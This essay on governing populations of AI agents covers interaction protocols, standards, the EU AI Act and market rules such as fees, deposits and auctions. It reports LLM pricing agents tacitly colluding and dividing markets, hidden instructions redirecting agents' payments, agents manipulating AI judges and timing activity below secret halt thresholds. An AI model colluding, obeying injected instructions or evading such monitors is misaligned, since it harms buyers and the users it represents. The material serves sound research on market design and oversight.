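Booking a $200 hotel room shows what the main interaction protocols do. The traveller's agent first connects to the hotel's tools through MCP, which lets it discover functions such as a room search that needs a date and a number of guests. MCP relies on OAuth for authorisation and on a related standard, OpenID Connect, for authentication (Booth et al.). The agent therefore presents a token that shows which functions it may use.

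One OAuth extension lets the traveller authorise something as specific as a single booking of up to $250. Another ties the token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token but not the key cannot use it.

If the hotel has its own agent, the two agents can communicate through A2A. The hotel's agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its address and the sign-in methods it accepts. The traveller's agent opens a task by sending a message, and both agents can follow the task's progress. For payment, the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, adds mandates, which are signed statements of what the traveller has authorised the agent to buy and under what conditions. If the traveller disputes the charge, the hotel and the bank can check what the traveller agreed to.

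By the end, the parties have settled the form of the messages, the agent's permissions and the traveller's consent. The protocols do not check whether $200 is a competitive price, and they would transmit a cartel's price in the same way. They also do not limit total activity. If a thousand travellers sign valid mandates for a town with 100 rooms, all the mandates remain valid. The hotel can refuse an agent that habitually cancels, but the protocols do not set a fine for cancelling or require other hotels to refuse the agent.

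Protocol designers have a good reason to leave these questions open, because a common message format is more useful if auctions, fixed-price shops and regulated exchanges can all adopt it. The format can also make market rules easier to apply. For example, a hotel could include a charge for idle holds in its offer, and a signed mandate would prove that the traveller had accepted it, but somebody would still have to decide how much to charge.

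### Whether a standards body could write the missing rules

The definition of a standard allows it to include rules such as a random delay before selling or a deposit on each hotel hold. NIST already allows overlays to fill in values that its general controls leave blank, so an overlay could presumably set a maximum rate of activity.

The technical means to apply a common rule are also developing. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that it had taken over a standard for controlling agents while they run. Under OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, agent platforms provide points where a policy can intervene, and developers can move the same policy from one platform to another. A random delay written once could then run in agents built by many companies, if the agents' deployers installed it.

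Authentication protects a company even if no competitor adopts it, whereas a delay mainly protects others. NIST lets organisations adopt as many or as few of the overlay's suggestions as they like. This is sensible for controls that benefit the organisation using them, but it would not work for the delay.

The right delay would also change with the number of agents and the state of the market. An exchange can adjust a delay during the day, but standards bodies take months or years to revise their documents. They could write the formula for the delay and let the exchange set the numbers.

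The membership of standards committees can also be a problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that industry involvement in setting standards for the EU's AI Act could weaken the constraints on agents. Committee members may also be tempted to overstep when they discuss prices. For example, hotels that met to agree on a common fee for holds could be investigated for price fixing.

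Legislators could solve the adoption problem by making the standard compulsory, and a public authority could set the fee. The standards body would then be publishing a market rule, and it or the authority would need market data, economic expertise and the power to impose penalties. Advocates of market design could accept this arrangement, since they care more about what the rules contain than about who publishes them. But it gives up the original claim that security standards are enough in the form that organisations can adopt and audit now.

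### The EU AI Act and the regulation of artifacts

The EU's AI Act already makes technical requirements legally binding. It combines bans with conformity assessments modelled on product safety law. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is badly suited to agents because it mainly regulates the models and systems that companies put on the market, rather than how agents operate in real settings.

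Under the Act, the strictest duties for AI systems depend heavily on the intended use, while those for general-purpose models depend mainly on capabilities, for which the Act uses computing power as a proxy. An agent's risk also depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings, which may all change after the assessment. If a deployer gives a calendar assistant access to a bank account, the risk rises, but the assistant's legal category may stay the same.

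An AI agent's performance can depend heavily on where it is used. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. A second version, with improved models and better oversight tools, performed much better than the first in the company's own offices. But Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the *Wall Street Journal*. This is one anecdote involving small sums, but an assessment based only on the office trial would have been misleading.

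The problem is worse when agents interact. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing interacting agents requires at least information about the whole ecosystem, which no single company can obtain. The Act instead assigns duties to particular roles, such as the provider of a model or the deployer of a system, and companies that make tools for agents often fall outside these roles. California and New York have passed laws that base the heaviest duties on characteristics of the developer rather than of what it builds, but these laws cover only large developers and could miss a capable agent from a small company.

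The best answer to this criticism is that the Act does cover how systems behave in use. Guda and colleagues point out that Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and halt these systems while they operate, with stronger oversight for more autonomous systems. Authorities can also order a company to correct a system or withdraw it from the market, and under some conditions can ask third parties to cut off access to it.

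Regulating the artifact is sometimes also the most direct way to prevent a joint harm. For example, an authority could order the developer to correct the faulty update to the shared booking model. Rules on each deployer's conduct would be slower and would probably miss some deployers. The Act also doesn't have to govern every kind of conduct, because competition, contract and financial law still apply. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves recommend using existing law for the environments in which agents operate.

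This answer works better for single agents than for populations. Articles 12 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems, which do not include every agent, and the EU has postponed their duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even when the articles apply, they cover the logs and off switch of one system at a time, which is not enough to trace a cartel or stop a sell-off.

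Gardhouse and colleagues suggest starting with the information companies must already collect under the Act, and pooling it in the EU's AI Office or another central body. That would be a practical first step towards a view of the whole population of agents, but the office is small for the task. In late 2025 it had about 125 staff across six units, which also handle research, robotics and other work. METR, a private organisation, employs 30 people just to evaluate what the most advanced models can do as agents.

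## The case for rules on markets and incentives

Even if the AI Office could see what every agent in Europe was doing, this would not change what any deployer earns from its agents. Advocates of market rules start with those earnings. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Agents that meet every security control can still settle into an equilibrium that harms them all, or harms outsiders.
2. A deployer who restrains its own agent bears a cost and loses business to deployers who do not.
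3. Rules that bind every participant change what pays, so restraint no longer puts anyone at a disadvantage.
4. Some authority can enforce such rules.

On this view, companies and governments should deal with population-level risks mainly through rules on how agents interact and what their deployers earn and pay. Proving that bad equilibria can exist is easy. Whether the rules can be enforced is much less certain, because most of the tools for enforcing them have been proposed but not built.

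### A bad equilibrium among well-secured agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with repetitive entries makes everyone's searches less accurate and more expensive. To use invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 agents use the database and that a redundant entry costs each of them $0.001, or $10 in total. The entry earns its writer $2, perhaps by promoting the writer's product.

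If every agent adds one such entry, each deployer earns $2 and bears 10,000 × $0.001 = $10 in search costs, so everyone is $8 worse off than if nobody had written anything. But a deployer that stops writing gives up $2 and saves only $0.001, its own share of the damage from its entry. Writing is the better choice whatever the others do, so in equilibrium everyone writes.

Every agent has a valid credential, writes only where it is allowed to, and adds no malicious text, so no security control has failed. A cap on entries would be too loose or too strict, like the cap on hotel holds.

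### The cost of acting alone

A deployer that holds back when everyone else keeps writing loses $10, compared with $8 for each of its competitors. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) tells a similar story. A hundred fishing boats set out and get a radio message to turn back because there are whales ahead. Ninety do, some because their captains care about the whales and others because they fear a fine. The other ten carry on and return with a catch, while the ninety have none. Fewer captains may turn back next time.

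Bariach and Law expect agents to face choices about whether to heed warnings in places with no authority to enforce rules, no fines and no reputations. Well-behaved agents could lose out there to those that ignore warnings. Bariach and Law still consider it essential to train safe models, but they want equally serious investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact.

The story is an illustration, and its lesson applies only to restraint that mainly benefits other people, such as a delay before selling shares.

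*Distributional AGI Safety* describes how careful agents may disappear from the market. Safety checks take computing power and slow an agent down, and customers who cannot tell a careful agent from a careless one will tend to choose whichever is faster and cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. This could work for checks that protect the customer, but customers have much less reason to pay for checks that protect strangers, so the market would probably have to require certificates for those.

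### How a fee changes what pays

Suppose the database operator charges $10 for each redundant entry. Every writer would now pay $10 to earn $2, so they all stop. Nobody pays the fee, and every deployer is $8 better off than before.

A $3 fee would also have stopped this writer, but it would let through one that earns $5 by doing the same $10 of damage. A $50 fee would block an entry worth $15 to its writer, even though the gain exceeds the $10 of damage. Setting the fee equal to the damage avoids both mistakes. If an entry earns its writer *b* and costs each of *n* users *c*, the fee is *nc*, and the writer goes ahead only when *b* is greater than *nc*. With 500 users, the damage and the fee would each be 50 cents, and the $2 entry would rightly go ahead.

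The operator has to estimate the damage an entry does, but does not need to know what the entry is worth to its writer. Tomašev and colleagues propose calculating the fee automatically when an agent submits an entry, based on how closely the text resembles verified entries already in the database. The fee would be high for an entry that was 95% redundant and low for one that was new and verifiable. They acknowledge that similarity is only a rough guide to harm. A second independent report of the same fact is redundant but may be valuable, and a writer could reword old material to make it look new.

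Tomašev and colleagues also consider a very small tax on every interaction between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions, though they warn that it has downsides. At a tenth of a cent per message, a negotiation of 20 messages would cost two cents, while an agent that sent a million messages to probe other agents for weaknesses would pay $1,000. The tax would also fall on useful messages.

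### The sandbox economy

Someone has to run the market in which agents pay such fees. *Virtual Agent Economies* uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. People may design such an economy deliberately, or it may emerge as agents spread. Sandbox economies also differ in their permeability, the extent to which events inside and outside affect each other. A laboratory market that uses play money is deliberate and almost impermeable.

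Tomašev and colleagues expect the default to be an accidental and highly permeable economy, which in practice means that agents join the existing human one. This has largely happened with personal shopping agents, whose users already spend ordinary money at ordinary shops. One company can't reverse this alone, because permeability results from many separate decisions, and reducing it requires coordination among those who make them.

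A deliberate sandbox could have its own currency, with supervised exchange into ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would do less damage outside it. Building on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Tomašev and colleagues also propose using the currency to promote fairness. Each user would start with the same amount, which their agents would spend in auctions for shared resources such as computing power.

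The standard for a fair result is the envy test. Suppose Ana and Ben each start with 100 credits. Ana's agent pays 70 for a room by the beach, leaving her 30, and Ben's pays 40 for a room near the station, leaving him 60. The result passes if neither prefers the other's room and remaining credits to their own. But even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid more cleverly. People without an agent would also need some other way to take part.

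### Four layers of defence

*Distributional AGI Safety* includes market rules in a wider safety plan. Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that combine their skills. To produce a financial report, for example, a coordinating agent could have one agent find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them. A developer that tests each agent separately could miss what the group can do.

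They propose four layers of defence:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Shape how agents behave as a group | Fees for harm to others, deposits, reputation, automatic halts, identity, least privilege |
| Baseline agent safety | Set minimum requirements for entering and staying in the market | Certified resistance to attack, reliable shutdown, a separate sandbox for each agent |
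| Monitoring and oversight | Find failures that the rules did not anticipate | Live risk indicators, independent human overseers, repeated test attacks |
| Regulatory mechanisms | Supply outside authority | Legal liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

Tomašev and colleagues call market design the primary layer, but they don't reject security standards. An agent would need to pass security checks before it could trade, and standards in the regulatory layer would help insurers and investors price risk. Market design itself includes identity and least privilege. Their disagreement with advocates of security standards is therefore mostly about where to put the main effort.

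The layers protect best if they fail for unrelated reasons. If each missed 10% of harmful events independently, only one harmful event in 10,000 would get past all four. The real share would probably be much higher, because several of the measures depend on knowing who the deployer is. If a deployer can operate under invented names, fees, deposits, reputation and liability all become weaker at once.

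### Deposits, reputation and halts

Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring an agent to pay a deposit before accepting a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer verifies that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool. The market can therefore collect the penalty without first tracking down the deployer.

The required deposit depends on how often the overseer catches cheats. If a deployer would gain $300 by cheating and the overseer catches one cheat in four, the deposit has to exceed $1,200. In general, it must be larger than *g*/*q*, where *g* is the gain from cheating and *q* is the chance of being caught. A very large deposit can make up for poor detection, but it raises costs for honest deployers. If the overseer also wrongly condemns 1% of honest agents, a $1,200 deposit costs an honest deployer an average of $12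 per task. If the overseer caught only one cheat in 40, the deposit would have to exceed $12,000, and the average cost to an honest deployer would rise to more than $120 per task.

Reputation systems penalize agents that break the rules by reducing their future earnings. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a marketplace signs a digital credential stating, for example, that a seller's agent has completed 500 sales. The agent keeps the credential and shows it to a buyer's agent, which can verify the signature and decide whether to trust the marketplace. A regulator could revoke the credential of an agent that breaks the rules.

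Suppose a deployer can gain $300 by cheating, and its good record is worth $800 in future business. With a one-in-four chance of detection, cheating loses it $200 on average, which is not enough to deter it. Adding a $500 deposit that it forfeits if caught raises the average loss to $325, which is enough. Even with the deposit, the penalty would not deter a deployer that could recover its standing by registering a new agent, so newcomers have to start with less trust than agents with a good record. That makes it harder for honest newcomers to enter the market.

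Automatic halts are for harm that spreads too quickly for fees or reputation to stop. They resemble circuit breakers on stock exchanges, but Tomašev and colleagues would begin with milder steps. A sudden jump in transactions could first trigger higher trading costs for the fastest agents or a limit on their rate of requests. Only a more serious breach would pause all non-essential activity. Trading would resume once overseers had identified the problem and, where necessary, contained it.

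Agents may learn to stay just below a known threshold, for example by spreading a burst of orders over a slightly longer time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret, as auditors do with some of their checks. But this secrecy also prevents honest deployers from configuring their agents to avoid the triggers.

### False names and the need for identity

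Some market rules fail if one bidder can pose as several. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price auction from one good, such as the last hotel room, to several. Each bidder states what it would pay for every combination of goods, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total value. Each winner pays for the loss it causes the other bidders, which is the most value they could have obtained without it minus the value they obtain with it. Honest bidding is again the best strategy, as long as each bidder uses only one name.

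*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) showed what happens without that condition. To illustrate, a seller might offer two hours of computing time. A translation company values each hour at $6 and both at $12. A film studio needs both hours for one job, so it would pay $8 for the pair and nothing for a single hour.

| How the translation company bids | What it pays | What it gains |
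|---|---|---|
| Under one name, $12 for both hours | $8 | $12 − $8 = $4 |
| Under two names, $6 for a different hour each | $2 + $2 = $4 | $12 − $4 = $8 |

If the company bids under one name, it deprives the studio of a pair of hours worth $8, so it pays $8. If it bids under two names, the payment for each is calculated separately. Without the first name, the other bidders could get at most $8 of value, with both hours going to the studio. With it, they get $6, the value of the other hour to the company's second name. The first name therefore pays $8 − $6 = $2, and by the same calculation so does the second. The company pays $4 in total because the auctioneer mistakes its second bid for an independent bidder's.

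More generally, suppose a bidder values each of two goods at *v* and both at 2*v*, while a rival wants only the pair and would pay *R* for it. If *R* lies between *v* and 2*v*, bidding under two names instead of one lowers the bidder's total payment from *R* to 2(*R* − *v*), a saving of 2*v* − *R*.

In this example, the hours still go to the bidder that values them most, and only the seller loses. The damage is greater when the hours go to a bidder that values them less. If each hour were worth only $3 to the translation company, it should lose to the studio. But by bidding $6 under each of two names, it would pay $4 for two hours worth $6 to it, and the studio would get nothing.

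A cleverer payment formula cannot solve the problem in general. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for combinations of goods can always give them to those who value them most and also make honest bidding under one name the best strategy. The same figures show why:

- Suppose two genuinely separate companies each want one hour at $6, and the studio would pay $8 for both. An efficient auction gives each company its hour. It cannot charge either of them much more than $2, since a company could win just as well by claiming that the hour was worth $2.01.
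- One company posing as both would therefore pay at most about $4. To remove the reason for posing, the auction must charge no more than about $4 to a company that bids $12 under its own name.
- But then a company that values the pair at only $6 would gain by claiming $12, because it would win and pay about $4. Honest bidding is no longer the best strategy.

Auctions that resist false names exist, but their guarantees are weaker. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, the worst-case value from any such auction of *m* items is at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible, which is two thirds for two items and a fifth for nine. Ordinary auctions may do much better than this worst case.

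False names are also harmless in some markets. Yokoo and colleagues showed that the VCG auction is safe from them when the goods are substitutes, such as identical rooms when each extra room is worth no more to a bidder than the last. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* shows that a bidder also cannot profit from false names if the combined valuation of all the other bidders is submodular, which means that an extra good adds less value the more goods they already have. The studio does not meet this condition because a single hour is worthless to it. Travel agents could often fail to meet it too, since a flight may be useless without a hotel.

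Where neither condition holds, the remedy is to identify each agent's owner. If the auctioneer knows that both names belong to the translation company, it can combine the two bids and charge $8. *Distributional AGI Safety* would require every agent, including those created by other agents, to register a cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity before entering the market.

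Linking an agent's identity to its owner matters more than the cryptography behind it. *Virtual Agent Economies* includes a type of identifier that anyone can derive from a new cryptographic key. It suits disposable agents, but it would let a company bid under many names. Stronger schemes check that each account belongs to a different person, through links to people already verified or an iris scan. Even these would not settle whether two subsidiaries count as one bidder, and no form of identity stops two separate companies from agreeing on their bids.

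Identity checks also threaten privacy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An agent could prove it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget. These proofs can also make it hard to connect an agent's activities over time. In an auction, however, the auctioneer needs to know whether two bids come from the same owner, so a scheme would have to link an owner's bids within one auction but not across auctions.

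### Whether agents respond to incentives

Mechanism designers usually assume that participants pursue their own interests competently, but language models may not. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how they behave in a simulated market built mainly by Microsoft researchers. Assistant agents represented customers, and service agents represented restaurants or building contractors. The agents could search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. Each assistant was told what its customer wanted, but had to find out which businesses offered it and at what price.

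The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller had 33 customers and 99 businesses. Both used synthetic data. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. An order counted as suitable only if it met every requirement, and a suitable order was worth twice the average price of the items. If the items usually cost $20, a suitable order at $18 gave the customer a gain of $22, and an unsuitable one at the same price gave a loss of $18. The researchers ran each experiment five times and added up the customers' gains.

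When the assistants received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. Results were worse with an ordinary text search, but the leading models still outperformed a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the other requirements.

The assistants performed worse when they had more options. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many appeared in the results.

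The most important finding for market design is that assistants favor the first proposal they receive. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose a contractor's first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, a restaurant gains more from replying faster than from lowering its prices or improving its food. A seller's agent that paused for a safety check could lose most of its sales.

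Some assistants were also easy to manipulate. Bansal and colleagues had businesses try to sway the assistants with fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the hidden instructions often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models.

Developers have since released much stronger models, so the percentages may not apply to agents in late 2026. The market was also static, and neither side could learn from earlier sales. But the results still show that a designer should check how agents choose before relying on price competition. The marketplace might fix the speed problem simply by collecting proposals for a minute and then showing them all together in random order, much as a sealed-bid auction does.

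*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied GPT-5.1 agents in markets for expert services such as repairs, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. In one-off dealings, sellers regularly offered terms on which buyers could expect to lose, and many markets broke down. Buyers stayed away even when prices gave sellers no reason to cheat. The agents generally cooperated much less successfully than people in similar experiments.

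When the agents dealt with one another repeatedly, sellers soon lowered their prices and buyers returned, which gives some support to the idea that repeated contact helps markets work. But buyers returned even when profit margins still gave sellers a reason to cheat, so the result does not show that reputation made sellers honest. Market institutions also had a much more ambiguous effect on welfare than they do among people. This weakens the third premise, because a rule that improves a human market may do little in a market of agents.

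Simulation results can also be misleading. In *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a market guardrail produced strong results, but they depended largely on the scaffold around the models. Changing the sellers' incentives did not move their profits consistently in one direction. Tests with scripted sellers showed that the guardrails created value only when sellers had a particular way of destroying it. Otherwise, the guardrails might just redistribute or reduce value. Researchers therefore need to confirm that simulated agents respond to incentives before recommending or rejecting a rule.

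Advocates of market rules can reply that the deployer pays the fee even if its agent ignores it. A company billed $10 each for 5,000 redundant entries can give its agent new instructions or replace it. Good rules can also simplify the agent's task. In a second-price auction, for example, the harness could submit the user's maximum price without using the model to choose a strategy. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that agents may follow formal instructions more consistently than people, although their behaviour can depend on the prompt and context.

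This reply is convincing for slow, repeated harms such as clutter in a database. It is weaker for sudden harms, because a sell-off can be over in minutes and a deployer may take days to react to a bill.

### Leaks, AI judges and markets without an operator

A sandbox is valuable only if its agents can affect the outside world, but any channel that lets them do so can also let harm out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They would have people approve payments, messages and other outputs that leave the sandbox, but they concede that agents could overwhelm or manipulate those people. If agents made a million payments a day and each person could check one a minute for eight hours, the market would need more than 2,000 checkers.

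*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes starting with narrow markets that are easier to control, through supervised trials such as managing a university campus's energy grid, running a city's delivery vehicles or sharing out water in a farming district. These trials would provide useful evidence, but they would not contain the shopping agents already in use. Many market rules, however, do not need a sandbox. A hotel can charge for idle holds, and an auctioneer can require bidders to identify themselves, while the agents remain in the ordinary economy. Leakage is therefore a serious problem for containment but a much smaller one for fees and deposits.

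AI judges are harder to do without. A smart contract, a program that releases payment when agreed conditions are met, can check whether a report arrived on time but not whether it is good. Tomašev and colleagues would let an AI judge decide that, but the agent under review would have a strong incentive to manipulate the judge. In the deposit example, suppose half of the cheats that the overseer would have caught could persuade the judge to clear them. The detection rate would fall from one in four to one in eight, and the necessary deposit would double to $2,400.

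*Distributional AGI Safety* calls for AI judges to come from independent bodies, be protected against manipulation and be strictly tested. *Virtual Agent Economies* adds human review of complex or high-stakes cases. The differences between models in the Microsoft experiments suggest that choosing judges carefully would help, but even a judge that resists known tricks may fail against new ones. Market operators can limit the damage by using AI judges only when simpler checks are impossible. For example, a date check is enough to decide whether a guest owes a fee for cancelling a room the day before arrival.

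The fourth premise is weakest in open settings, where no operator can charge a fee or hold a deposit. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Deployers could also move their agents to whichever platform charged the lowest fees.

A single operator for all agents would solve the problem of jurisdiction, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful companies, or even a group of agents, could capture the central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or turn them against others. Baronchelli prefers to divide the powers among different institutions. Courts, competition authorities, payment companies and insurers already govern human trade this way, without a common operator.

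Legislators could help by making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents, an option that *Virtual Agent Economies* also mentions. This would be easier to enforce against shops and hotels than against the agents' deployers, because a hotel has an address and a business to lose. Countries would still have to recognise one another's registers, and someone would have to decide cases in which the agents, their deployers and the hotel are all in different jurisdictions.

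## Collusion between agents as a test

Price fixing should be one of the easier harms for market rules to handle, because the sellers serve the same market and competition authorities can already fine them.

Collusion is explicit when sellers agree on what to charge, for instance by email. In tacit collusion, sellers make no agreement, but each keeps its price high, or its output low, because it expects its rivals to retaliate if it doesn't. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) treats the threat of retaliation as the defining feature of a cartel. Prices can be high for other reasons, but a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts them.

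A security audit finds no intrusion in tacit collusion because each agent does only what it is authorised to do, as in the earlier example of two hotels' pricing agents. Even the threat of retaliation does not appear in the logs while every seller complies, because nobody has to carry it out.

### A quantity game with two firms

Suppose two firms make the same good, and each decides every round how much to produce. Each unit costs 40 to make. If the firms produce *Q* units in total, the price is 100 − *Q*/2, so every extra unit lowers the price for both.

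A firm that makes *q* units while its rival makes *r* earns *q* × (60 − (*q* + *r*)/2). Its profit is largest when *q* = 60 − *r*/2. If both firms follow that rule, each makes 40 units, the 80 units sell at 60 each, and each firm earns 20 per unit, or 800 in total. Neither can gain by changing its output alone, so this is the equilibrium.

A company that owned both firms would make only 60 units, sell them at 70 and earn 1,800. Two separate firms could share this profit by making 30 units each. Each would earn 900, so collusion would be worth 100 per round to each firm. Buyers would lose 700 in total, because they would pay 10 more for each of the 60 units and go without another 20, while the firms would jointly gain 200.

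Each firm is tempted to cheat. While its rival makes 30 units, a firm earns most by making 45, which brings in 1,012.50 instead of 900. But if the rival then permanently returns to 40 units, the firm that cheated earns 100 less in every later round than it would have by colluding. Two such rounds more than cancel the gain of 112.50, so an agent that expects the game to continue may do better by continuing to collude.

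### From pricing algorithms to language models

Researchers showed that software could learn to collude before companies had language-model agents to deploy. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had pairs of simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error and could not communicate, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other punished it before both returned to the high price.

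Lin and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in a quantity game with two goods. One firm could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and its rival had the opposite costs. The agents could not message each other, and nobody told them to collude. In all ten runs with these costs, each firm almost took over the market for the good it made more cheaply.

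### The Institutional AI experiment

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used Lin's market to compare two remedies. They paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with one another, for six pairings. They ran each pairing 15 times under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime.

In the first regime, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a written prohibition on colluding, dividing up the products or restricting output, with a warning that someone might be monitoring them. The third regime replaced the prohibition with monitoring and sanctions. A program checked the firms' quantities against fixed thresholds each round, and a second program moved offenders up a ladder:

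- A warning, which cost nothing.
- A fine of 35% of the round's profit, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200.
- Suspension for a fixed period, such as five rounds, during which the firm produced nothing.

A firm could also earn a credit for two rounds of improved conduct and use it to reduce its fine. Each round, every agent received a notice explaining its status, its penalties and how to recover.

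Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run on concentration, which is high when one firm makes most of a good, and specialisation, which is high when a firm puts most of its output into one good. They compared both with the equilibrium, in which each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. If each firm made only its cheaper good, concentration would be 86% above the equilibrium level and specialisation 267% above it, which counts as severe collusion.

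| Tier | Specialisation, or concentration, above equilibrium | No rules | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | Any excess below tier 2 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2, moderate | Over 25%, or over 15% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3, strong | Over 75%, or over 50% | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4, severe | Over 150%, or over 80% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

A run also falls in tier 3 or 4 at somewhat lower values if both measures are high. No run reached tier 0, which requires no excess on either measure.

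The mean tier was 3.1 without rules, 3.0 with the prohibition and 1.8 with sanctions. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings. The prohibition did not reliably reduce it. The mean tier fell from 3.2 to 2.4 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 when GPT-5 Mini played itself.

Reading about the sanctions was not enough to make the agents comply. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. The first sanction typically took effect around round five. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from agents reacting to penalties, which is less useful when the first offence does serious harm.

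### How large a sanction has to be

Let *π*<sub>C</sub> be a firm's profit per round from colluding and *π*<sub>N</sub> its profit in equilibrium, so that collusion is worth Δ*π* = *π*<sub>C</sub> − *π*<sub>N</sub>. If a colluding firm incurs a sanction that costs it *S* with probability *p*, it expects to earn *π*<sub>C</sub> − *pS*. This is no better than competing when *π*<sub>C</sub> − *pS* ≤ *π*<sub>N</sub>, or

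*pS* ≥ Δ*π*.

As with deposits, a lower chance of detection requires a larger penalty. In the game with one good, Δ*π* is 100, so with a 25% chance of detection, the sanction's expected cost to a firm that is caught must be at least 100/0.25 = 400.

In this game, the experiment's first fine would be 315 (35% of 900), which would not deter a firm that faced a 25% chance of detection. The second would be 675 (75% of 900), which would deter it.

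The probability of detection and the gain from collusion must cover the same period. If an authority has one 25% chance of catching the firms every ten rounds, and each firm gains 1,000 over that period, the sanction must cost each firm at least 4,000.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had unusually favourable conditions for detecting collusion because their monitor received every firm's quantities every round. An outside authority can often see prices, but it normally has to ask firms for their output and costs.

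### Collusion that the tiers would miss

The monitor tracked specialisation and concentration, and the tiers are based on the same two measures. The notices also advised agents to diversify across goods, so an agent could improve its tier by following that advice without competing any harder.

Suppose both firms made 30 units of each good. Each good would sell at 70, compared with about 63 in equilibrium, and each firm would earn 1,500 per round instead of about 1,444. Buyers would be worse off, but the tiers would not record the arrangement, because a run in which the firms split both markets equally falls in tier 0. The monitor might have caught it through a separate signal for firms whose quantities stayed unusually similar.

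Total profit fell by 16% under sanctions, from about 79,800 to 66,800 per run. Buyers may therefore have benefited, but the fines account for some of the fall. A better test would report prices and buyers' losses alongside the tiers.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that monitored sanctions can break up market division. It gives much weaker evidence that they restore competitive prices.

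### More sellers and different models

Economists have long expected collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows. Keppo, Li and colleagues tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five.

Having five sellers does not always prevent collusion. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms of different sizes all used GPT-4. The four largest, which together held 95% of the market, consistently produced less than they would in equilibrium.

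Results also depend on which model the sellers use. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) ran markets with four sellers using the cheapest models from four providers. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought, compared with 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and zero for GPT. But GPT's prices drifted above the monopoly level, so buyers paid more while the sellers gained nothing, and a fine based on excess profit would have missed this harm.

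Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that mixed Gemini with other models were more collusive than single-model markets of those same models, because Gemini opened with the highest price and the others priced a few cents below it. Gemini then earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. This complicates enforcement, since the firm that leads prices upwards may not be the one that profits most.

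### High prices without a cartel

High prices alone do not establish that agents are colluding. Tran and Yu test for punishment by copying a running market and forcing one agent to cut its price in the copy. The original market shows what the rival would have done without the cut. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has matched the cut in full. A seller that maximizes only its current profit would also follow about a third of such a cut, so the test has to allow for that response.

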